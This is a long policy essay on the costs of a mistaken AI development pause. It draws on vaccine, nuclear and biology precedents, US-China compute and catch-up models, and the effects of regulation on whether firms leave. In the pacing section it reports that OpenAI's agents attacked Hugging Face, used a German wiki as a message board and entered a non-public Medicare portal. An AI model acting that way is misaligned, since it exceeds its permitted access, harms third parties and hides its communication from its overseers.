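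It isn't clear that the 2014 warning was a false alarm. Nobody has traced a pandemic to an American experiment of this type. But critics worried about a small yearly chance of an enormous disaster, and a few decades without one are weak evidence that they were wrong.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine, April 2021

On 13 April 2021, US health agencies paused use of the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine after six recipients developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later. By then they had confirmed 15 cases among about eight million recipients, so the risk was real but very small. The pause gave officials time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these clots worse.

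*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, gives the highest estimate of the harm. Kohler modelled how vaccination spreads through a population, then compared the actual figures with what the model predicted without the pause. He found 1.2 million fewer first doses a week, or about 11 million fewer people vaccinated by mid-June. The drop affected every manufacturer's vaccine. It could have led to 47,000 more Covid cases and 500 more deaths, far more than the clots would have caused. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, 500 deaths would be a loss of $5 billion from a ten-day pause.

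Other researchers found little or no effect. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used a large government survey and found no significant change in the trend of Americans' hesitancy about Covid vaccines, though people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) tracked about 56,000 unvaccinated people. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. But among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling until the pause and rose during it.

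These studies disagree partly because Kohler counts doses, while the surveys record what people said they would do. The government survey also ended on 26 April, three days after use of the vaccine resumed, so it could not detect an effect that built over several weeks.

The larger difficulty is that vaccination was about to slow anyway. According to the COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, the country was running out of people who were keen to be vaccinated. A contaminated factory in Baltimore had also cut the supply of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Advisory Board (2021) reports that daily doses fell 13 percent in a week, from 3.38 million to 2.95 million, but the pause may not explain all of that fall. Kohler's figure depends on how accurately his model predicted when the keen people would run out.

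Comparing countries partly avoids this problem. Several European governments paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 over similar clots, and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* found no significant difference in later vaccination between the two groups. The comparison would miss any loss of confidence common to both groups, since people in every country read the same news about clots. But that loss would come from the clots as much as from the pauses. Kohler's 11 million is therefore best read as an upper limit.

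Public confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 52 to 37 percent after the pause, according to a poll cited in *‘Erring on the side of rare events’*. Most Americans could take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead. South Africa also suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine that April, and the health blog Absolutely Maybe argues that the suspension did more damage there because the country had so few other doses.

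### Swine flu, 1976

In the swine flu campaign, the government responded to a false alarm by starting a program rather than stopping a technology. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided about $135 million, roughly $800 million in today's money.

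Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The government halted the campaign in December because about one extra recipient in 100,000, or some 400 people in all, had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary. About 30 vaccinated patients with the syndrome died. The halt also stopped vaccination against an ordinary flu strain, which officials did not resume for high-risk groups until February 1977.

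The alarm was false, but preparing for a pandemic was not obviously a mistake. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 116,000 Americans. If a vaccine could have prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would have saved about 1,160 lives on average even if the chance of that pandemic was only 2 percent.

Officials could have reduced the harm by paying manufacturers to produce the vaccine, storing it, and starting injections only if the virus appeared somewhere else. They would still have spent most of the money on a vaccine that nobody needed, but it would not have paralysed anyone. The risk in waiting was that flu can cross a country faster than clinics can vaccinate its people.

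### Nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan

An earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Germany shut almost half its reactors immediately and decided to close the rest by 2022. The last three stopped in April 2023.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) applied machine learning to hourly power plant data to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

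Their 2019 working paper had estimated the total at about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes its estimate that 1,100 extra deaths a year accounted for more than 70 percent of that sum, which implies a value of about $7.6 million per death. The large revision shows how much the total depends on the model. Researchers calculate such deaths from pollution levels rather than counting them individually, so nobody can identify the people who died.

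Even the lowest estimate of the cost is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. Japan's government estimates that cleaning up Fukushima and compensating its victims will cost roughly $200 billion. Accidents on that scale would have had to happen in Germany about once every 60 years to outweigh a loss of €3 billion a year. The world's reactors have had two accidents of comparable size, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have one about every 600 years.

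Japan gradually shut all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that the higher prices led households to use less energy, and that more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

A 2020 research brief by Neidell and colleagues concludes that higher electricity prices after the Fukushima accident probably caused more deaths within four years than the accident did. It cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. To exceed that combined total, the higher prices would have had to cause about 340 deaths a year over the four years.

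That conclusion requires extending results from the places studied to the whole country. The abstract of the 2019 version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, stated that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The later version's abstract reports only that higher prices increased deaths in cold weather. The evidence that deaths rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for the national total.

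Japan could reverse part of its decision because operators kept many reactors in working order and a new regulator wrote stricter standards. By the end of 2024, 14 of the country's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted, while Germany had begun dismantling its reactors.

### Why Americans stopped building reactors

Opponents of an AI pause often cite US nuclear power as a case where restrictions outlasted the fear that produced them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most studies of people living nearby found no clear effect on their health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted no full operating licences for more than a year. It then demanded new equipment, better training and evacuation plans, including for plants already under construction.

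The owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island spent roughly $6 billion on it, but local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed in 1989 without ever operating commercially. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no permit for a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. Congress did not tell the commission until 2024 to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

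The decline in US reactor orders began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil crisis and then grew less than half as fast, so utilities needed fewer new power plants of any kind. Construction continued after the accident, and the number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished plants they had already started.

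High interest rates also made slow projects much more expensive. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over ten years and borrows at 12 percent, interest adds about 75 percent to the cost of the plant. Finishing in six years would cut that to about 35 percent, and borrowing at 5 percent for ten years would cut it to about 26 percent. Regulatory delay and high interest rates each increased the cost of the other, so analysts can't simply assign each a separate share of the added cost.

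More recent projects suggest that construction itself is a large part of the problem. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Builders had started before the design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt. Finland and France, which have different regulators, also finished new reactors more than a decade late. South Korea kept its costs much steadier by building similar reactors one after another.

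American regulation probably turned a slump in reactor construction into something closer to a permanent stop. After three decades with hardly any new projects, the country had lost many of the suppliers and experienced builders it needed to recover, so looser rules alone would not have made reactors cheap again.

### Why some fields recovered

| Stop | Planned length | Actual length | Main substitute | Recovery |
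|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | until a conference | 7 months | other experiments | rapid growth |
| Gain-of-function research | 12 months | 38 months | safer virus studies | partial, then new limits |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | a few days | 10 days | other vaccines | little clear effect on overall vaccination |
| Japanese reactors | none set | more than 4 years for some, permanent for others | imported fossil fuel | partial |
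| German reactors | permanent | permanent | coal and imports | none |
| New US reactors | none set | 34 years between permits | coal, then gas | very limited |

An intended end date does not ensure that a pause ends on time. The gain-of-function review had one and still lasted more than three times as long as planned. The vaccine pause ended on time because a committee had a scheduled meeting to answer a specific question, and the agencies that had imposed the pause could lift it the same day. The gain-of-function researchers had to wait for outside consultants, an advisory board, the White House and finally the health department. In Japan, restarting a reactor also depended on local governments and courts. An AI pause that several agencies or countries had to agree to end would be more like the gain-of-function and Japanese cases.

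Recovery also depends on what is left when the stop ends. The biologists of 1975 still had their laboratories, grants and students. A closed reactor loses its operators and licence, and nobody can reopen it once it has been dismantled. An AI developer would be somewhere in between. Its chips would survive a pause of a year or two, though newer ones would make them less valuable, and it could keep paying its engineers if it could still sell existing models.

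The worst measured harm from the nuclear shutdowns came from how people replaced the lost power or did without it. Germans burned more coal, and Japanese households went without heat. Researchers kept from new AI models would mostly use older ones, which causes no comparable pollution. They could still lose a treatment or safety tool that only a better model would have found, but that would be a missed benefit, not deaths caused by a substitute.

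Missed benefits are much harder to count than direct harms, which biases the comparison between these cases. Nuclear shutdowns look the most harmful partly because economists can estimate deaths from coal smoke, while nobody can estimate the deaths that might have been prevented by a flu experiment a cautious virologist never proposed. The small measured harm from the biology stops is therefore weak evidence that the true harm was small.

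The choice of cases creates another bias. People remember Asilomar because genetic engineering later prospered, and the nuclear shutdowns because they lasted so long. People also judge in hindsight which warnings were false. Few historians study short pauses that caused no trouble, such as the many clinical trials that regulators halt briefly over a suspected side effect. An average taken from famous cases would therefore be a poor guide to the likely cost of the next stop.

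AI may be starting to speed up its own development, which none of these technologies did. If a field improves by 10 percent a year, a one-year stop leaves it about 9 percent below where it would have been. If it doubles every year, the same stop leaves it 50 percent below. In both cases the field reaches each later milestone one year late, provided progress resumes at its old speed, but users of the faster field miss much more during that year. Reactors and vaccines improved too slowly for this difference to matter much, so officials who rely on their history could underestimate the losses from even a short AI pause on a false alarm.

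## Would a pause hand the lead to China?

When Paul Berg and his colleagues called for a stop to some genetic experiments in 1974, they asked scientists everywhere, and most complied. The US government, by contrast, could halt frontier AI development only at companies within its reach. Chinese developers, whose best models are some months behind, could keep going. If the warning then proved false, the United States would have given up some of its lead needlessly and might not regain it.

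### What Washington and Beijing say

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge to China if it had a moratorium on AI development. He thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies held accountable for what they build, but also stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Amodei told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

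Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported these remarks for the Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper. Chinese experts cited in the article saw little difference between the two American camps and thought both wanted to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies were nervous about Chinese progress and wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against fear-mongering and vicious competition.

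The experts offer no evidence about anyone's motives, but they are right about part of Amodei's plan, which included tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that copy American models. Those measures would help the United States slow down without falling behind, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing that a slowdown is about safety. Both governments do express concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

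### Months, chips and use

Johnson did not say what kind of lead he meant. People who discuss the race use at least three measures of a lead, and a pause would affect each one very differently.

The most common measure of the American lead is the number of months between comparable American and Chinese models. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The technology writer Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The AI Futures Project uses four to eight months.

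Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, gives a similar result. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162. The American model GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that score exactly six months earlier. Abu Baker (2026) had argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that American companies could safely slow down for a month without China's agreement, and a commenter replied with this comparison.

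The gap varies with the task. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The size of the measured gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, which Qi cites, put the overall performance difference between the best models from each country at 2.7 percent. In July, Moonshot AI claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best US models, including Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). American and British government testers then examined K3's hacking skills in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*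 (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). These figures leave out models in both countries that outsiders can't test.

The gap in total compute is much wider. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of the relevant computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Wang's figure is 7 to 1, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at 10 to 1 and growing. Planned spending also differs widely. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American data-centre owners plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

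No comparable number exists for AI use across the economy and the armed forces. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to work in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it illustrates how a country can have the best models and still get less out of AI. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, so a lead of a few months barely matters on the battlefield. Cyberattacks are probably the main exception, because hackers can use a better model on the day they get it.

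| Measure | Recent estimates | Effect of a US frontier pause |
|---|---|---|
| Months between comparable models | US ahead by 4 to 9 months | shrinks from the start |
| Total compute | US has 6 to 10 times as much | little change while investment continues |
| Use in industry and the military | no agreed figure; China possibly ahead in industry | little change at first |

A frontier pause would therefore first threaten the area where America's lead is smallest. Foreign buyers could also switch to Chinese suppliers if they lost confidence in American ones, though the June 2026 controls led to more complaints than known departures.

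### How nine times the chips becomes twice the speed

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) bases his argument on the size of the US compute advantage. He accepts that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and asks how it would affect national security. The policy he considers would cap the compute that companies use for research but not the compute they use to serve customers. He concludes that the risk to US national security is probably acceptable. His argument applies much less well to a complete halt.

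Parrack starts with a 9-to-1 American advantage in compute. American compute is spread over several large developers, so one leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute yields about 1.9 times the research speed when both laboratories have equally capable models. This is close to a square-root rule, in which four times the compute doubles the speed, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87.

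If that is right, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29 percent of its own research compute (1/3.5) and use the rest for safety, security or customers. If it used twice the Chinese laboratory's research compute, it would still move about 1.4 times as fast.

But the estimate doesn't fit easily with the measured gap. If American research ran 1.9 times as fast and nothing leaked, the American lead would grow by almost 11 months' worth of Chinese progress every year. Instead, the gap has stayed near half a year, and in hacking it has narrowed. Either the speed advantage is smaller than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies make up most of the difference by learning from American work.

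Parrack also argues that compute matters even if the two countries' models are equally good. With nine times the chips, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several cyber defenders for every Chinese attacker. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China spent half its compute on research, it would have 0.5 units left for other work. If one American laboratory matched that research effort, the United States would have 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much. If three laboratories each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15.

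### Could slowing down cost nothing?

Moving fast has already delayed OpenAI. By Parrack's account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set the company back by weeks to months in 2026. Besides attacking Hugging Face, its agents had used a German software wiki as a message board and entered a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and be as fast overall as rushing.

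Mild pacing could make up for the time it loses by preventing setbacks. A company that works at 80 percent of full speed for a year loses 2.4 months, and OpenAI may have lost about as much by accident. When one company has a setback, the country loses less time than the company does, because competitors keep working. A twelve-month halt would have to prevent twelve months of setbacks to make up for the lost time, and nothing in OpenAI's record comes close to that. The benefit is also smaller on a false alarm, because if the models are safer than officials feared, a slower pace has fewer accidents to prevent.

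### Pooled compute, leaking chips and copied models

Parrack says China might pool its compute when the United States could not. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory, so national totals are the wrong measure. It estimates that China can match training runs on about 100,000 chips, and possibly some runs several times larger, though models might need millions of chips by 2030.

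China could eliminate the advantage on which Parrack's speed estimate rests by pooling its compute in one national project. Suppose the leading Chinese laboratory holds a quarter of China's compute. The leading American laboratory, with 3.5 times as much, then has about 88 percent of China's total, so the national project would have slightly more. To assemble it, Beijing would have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers, and connect machines in many places. It could hardly do this within a few months, but a long American pause would give it time and a motive.

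Failures in export controls would also matter more in a long pause than in a short one. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC, China's main chipmaker, to still be catching up with its Taiwanese competitor TSMC in yields and chip quality in 2027 and 2028. It warns that poor enforcement could let China make significant numbers of its own chips anyway. Anthropic has described a 2028 scenario in which Chinese developers catch up because the United States left loopholes in its controls. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in tighter rules. But chip factories take years to build, so new loopholes would change little during a six-month pause.

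Copying can be faster than either. Chinese developers can train their own models on an American model's answers, which is called distillation, or steal research secrets or the model itself. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China builds with its own chips, people and data from what it derives from the United States. They ask instead what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, because a slower leader gives a follower less to copy. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument.

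This holds only up to the level at which the leader stops. During a pause, Chinese companies could go on distilling existing American models, and a successful theft could close the whole gap in a day. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Harjas and Parrack both conclude that racing ahead with poor security may deliver better models to China. If so, a pause gives up less than it appears to, because the lead was never secure. Companies would have to use the time to improve their security, and a pause order alone wouldn't make them do it.

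### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Even if China releases models comparable to American ones six months later, it could take longer than six months to catch up after an American halt. The six-month gap measures how long China took to reach an old American level while the Americans were still producing new work to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to reach the present American level if the frontier stops.

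Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion to his paper on risk ceilings, turns this into a model. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which covers everything it learns from the leader. Let *a* be the speed of its own research, *G* the gap in capability when the leader halts, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If *a* and *δ* stay constant, the follower catches up after

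*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. With a six-month gap and a twelve-month catch-up, the formula implies that diffusion at first closes about 13 percent of the gap a month and the follower's own research about 3.4 percent. At that combined speed the gap would disappear in six months. But as it shrinks there is less left to copy, and the follower has to do more of the remaining work by itself.

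The twelve months is an assumption. Gan takes both it and the six-month gap from the AI Futures Project, then works out how much copying (diffusion) would make them consistent. In his full model, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The simplified formula gives 94 percent for a four-month gap and 58 percent for an eight-month gap.

That leaves very little Chinese research. At equal capability, Gan's follower works at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which it could reach with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Estimates of China's compute range from about a tenth to a sixth of the American total. Gan also tests followers that do more of their own research but still start six months behind. A follower working at 42 percent of the leader's speed catches up in 7.6 months, and one with the leader's compute and no diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. Parrack's 3.5-fold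 advantage implies a follower's speed of about 53 percent, and Gan's results suggest that at this speed China would draw level after about seven months.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving diffusion, or how much the follower learns from the leader, extends that to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. So if the United States pauses alone, better security at American laboratories may protect its lead more than further chip controls, though Gan doesn't estimate how hard either reduction would be to achieve.

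Pacing can prevent the overtaking. In Gan's main scenario, a leader stays ahead indefinitely if it keeps 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the follower has 1/3.5 of the leader's compute, the minimum rises to about 14 percent under the same equations. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027, which they expect to delay runaway AI progress by about a year. That is just above the minimum, so the United States would barely stay ahead and would have hardly any time to react if China sped up. Still, it would keep its lead, which it might lose in a year-long halt.

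### A solo pause compared with a mutual one

If the United States and China both pause, the gap between their best models stays the same. A mutual pause can therefore last longer than the leader could pause alone without falling behind. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent after a twelve-month American pause and 27 percent after a twelve-month mutual pause. A 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 7 percent.

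These figures assume that the first country to complete its AI programme ends the danger from the other country's programme too. If it doesn't, the risk is 94 percent after the solo pause and 79 percent after the 24-month mutual one. If the alarm is false, these reductions in risk are worth nothing, but the mutual pause still lets the United States keep its position because both countries lose the same months of AI progress.

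An agreement to pause still has to guard against cheating. Chips accumulate during a pause, so a country that secretly restarts can advance faster than it could have at the beginning. In Gan's scenario, China would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 if it cheated after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to notice. A chance of about 32 percent of catching a cheat would be enough to deter one, but raising the odds gets more expensive as the time shrinks, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side.

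With the values Gan chose, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, neither country signs. He writes that some of these values have no evidence behind them, so the figures are not a forecast. But they do show why a stable gap in public models could give false reassurance during an agreement.

A mutual pause also needs China's consent, and the Chinese experts Qi quotes treated even a voluntary American slowdown as a trick. Tighter chip controls would give the United States more time for a solo pause, but they would also confirm that suspicion. A government that hopes to turn a solo pause into a mutual one has to weigh these effects against each other. If it discovers the alarm was false, it can end a solo pause by itself, but ending a mutual one early may require talks or set off the race the agreement was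 meant to prevent.

### Does speed buy a lasting lead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 essay, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that countries gain little by giving up safeguards to win the AI race, a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, while policymakers were citing the race to justify weaker rules. If rivals can copy an advance within months, a government that scraps its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a brief lead. Abiri adds that clear rules can help an industry by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI makes every country less secure, including the one that wins the race.

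The later evidence mostly supports Abiri on how quickly leads erode. The gap in the 2026 Stanford figures is 2.7 percent, about the same as when he wrote, and a half-year lead is short by the standards of military technology. But Abiri is writing about safeguards, most of which slow development slightly or not at all. A company can test its models for dangerous abilities and still release new ones every few months. His argument shows that faster development may not widen the lead, but not that the lead would survive a pause, because the United States has kept its half-year advantage by continuing to develop.

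Even a brief lead might also matter. If AI soon does most AI research, the leading country could use its better models to improve faster, and a six-month lead could grow until no rival could catch up. Even without that, a government could use a temporary lead in hacking to break into a rival's networks. This is the best reply to Abiri and a reason to take Johnson's warning seriously.

The reply holds only if the leading country can protect its models from theft, use them to gain power before the rival catches up, and remain in control of them. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that people who fear a Chinese lead seldom say in which capabilities, by how much or for how long, and that they neglect manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make these irrelevant. The reply is therefore strongest if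 AI research accelerates sharply and people can still control the results.

### When a mistaken pause becomes a permanent loss

China could draw level during a pause without winning the race. A follower that passes the leader has nobody ahead to copy, and the leader restarts with more chips. In Gan's main scenario, the United States could halt for 36 months, fall behind after 12, and still be the first to build AI that outperforms top experts at everything, 3.6 months after restarting. That result depends on his assumption that Chinese research is very slow. His equations give much earlier deadlines if China can do more by itself:

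| Chinese research speed at equal capability | China draws level after | Latest US restart that still finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percent of the American speed (Gan's scenario) | 12 months | about 46 months |
| 33 percent (a 9-to-1 compute advantage) | about 8.5 months | about 29 months |
| 53 percent (a 3.5-to-1 advantage) | about 7 months | about 20 months |
| 100 percent (equal compute) | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

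The middle rows estimate the catch-up time from the cases Gan reports and apply the square-root rule to each compute advantage. The last column assumes that the halt begins when AI can automate software engineering, that better models then make research up to ten times as fast, and that the United States copies nothing from China after falling behind. American companies could learn a lot from Chinese models that anyone can download, which would make the deadlines later.

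Whether China would keep a lead gained during a pause depends on the kind of false alarm. If AI turns out not to speed up research much, being ahead does not help a country pull further ahead, and the side with more compute should eventually recover. If China drew level seven months into a twelve-month pause and was five months ahead by the end, American laboratories working 1.87 times as fast as Chinese ones would close the gap about six months after restarting and rebuild a six-month lead about seven months later. The loss would be real, especially in hacking and sales, but temporary. If instead AI does speed up research and people can control it safely, the officials were wrong only about the danger. The race was as important as Johnson says, and each month the pause continues after China overtakes becomes harder to win back.

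On current estimates, if the United States alone halted by mistake for up to about six months, it would probably lose most of its lead in models but still be able to recover. If the halt lasted between about seven and twelve months, China would probably catch up or move ahead, and recovery would depend on the United States having a large compute advantage that China had not offset by pooling its chips. A halt approaching 20 months could make the loss permanent. If China had already assembled a national project as large as the biggest American laboratory, the longest halt from which the United States could recover might be only four or five months.

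## Do AI developers leave when rules tighten?

Every estimate of how long the United States could halt frontier AI development and still recover its lead assumes that the companies will still be American when the halt ends. Opponents of regulation often predict that they would not be. They may mean that a company would move its headquarters, that its researchers would take jobs in another country, that it would train its models in foreign data centres, or that it would stay where it is and keep a product out of the regulated market.

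A company can withhold a product overnight, while a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build. Users who miss a product lose some months of its benefits, but if a leading laboratory leaves, the country loses tax revenue and expertise, and its officials lose much of their power over the technology that alarmed them.

### Apps and Europe's privacy law

Economists have studied companies' departures most closely under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

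Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps left the store in under a year, though together they had only about 3 percent of the market. The fall in new apps did more harm. The number of new apps dropped by 47 percent, and because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

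Developers gained nothing by moving, because the GDPR covers anyone who handles EU residents' data, wherever they are based. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 38 to 50 percent. Apps that disappeared from the German store also disappeared from stores outside the EU.

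This left the economists without an unaffected group for comparison. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) also offered another explanation for the exits. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would start removing outdated apps from its store, and 116,654 of them disappeared on one day in March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

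The critique weakens the result on exits much more than the result on entry. New apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven reported removing an app because of the law's requirements. So the law probably drove out some apps, but nobody knows how much of the one-third loss it caused.

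### Where investors put their money

The privacy law also seems to have reduced investment in young European technology companies. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared the change in European deals with the change in American ones. In the law's first four months, Europe had 17.6 percent fewer deals a week than if it had followed the American trend, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less.

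The same economists, using data up to April 2019, found 26.1 percent fewer deals a month, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was larger in the first six months than in the next six. Among companies that depended heavily on data, the drop was about 31 percent.

Comparing Europe with the United States exaggerates Europe's loss if investors moved money from one to the other. Suppose each had 100 deals and ten of Europe's moved to the United States. Europe would then have 90 and the United States 110, so Europe's deals would have fallen 18 percent relative to America's, although Europe had lost only 10 percent of its own. The economists found a similar drop when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, so a shift to the United States probably isn't the whole explanation.

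American investors pulled back from the European industries most exposed to Europe's privacy law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found a relative fall of 19.2 percent in those industries' funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones. It also found that Americans less often led a group of investors or invested alone.

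None of these figures measures how many companies moved. A founder who fails to raise money in Berlin may open in Boston or give up, and either way there is one fewer European deal. Frontier developers also differ from these start-ups because they raise billions of dollars from investors worldwide. The studies are more useful for predicting how strict rules might affect small newcomers that hope to compete with frontier developers.

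### Stem-cell scientists after 2001

The best evidence on whether researchers leave comes from US limits on stem-cell funding. In August 2001, President Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with state or private money. The limits lasted until March 2009.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) looked at how often later papers cited the field's founding work. It used RNA interference, another new area of biology that the policy didn't affect, to estimate what would have happened without it. American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the field had recovered much of it by 2007. Scientists at elite universities, who could find other funding more easily, recovered almost completely. Output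 also fell less among scientists who worked with foreign partners.

The loss is hard to see over the whole decade. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of them, the same as their share of RNA interference papers and more than their 29 percent share of other stem-cell papers. The two results are consistent if the United States fell behind early and then caught up, which it did years before the government lifted the limits.

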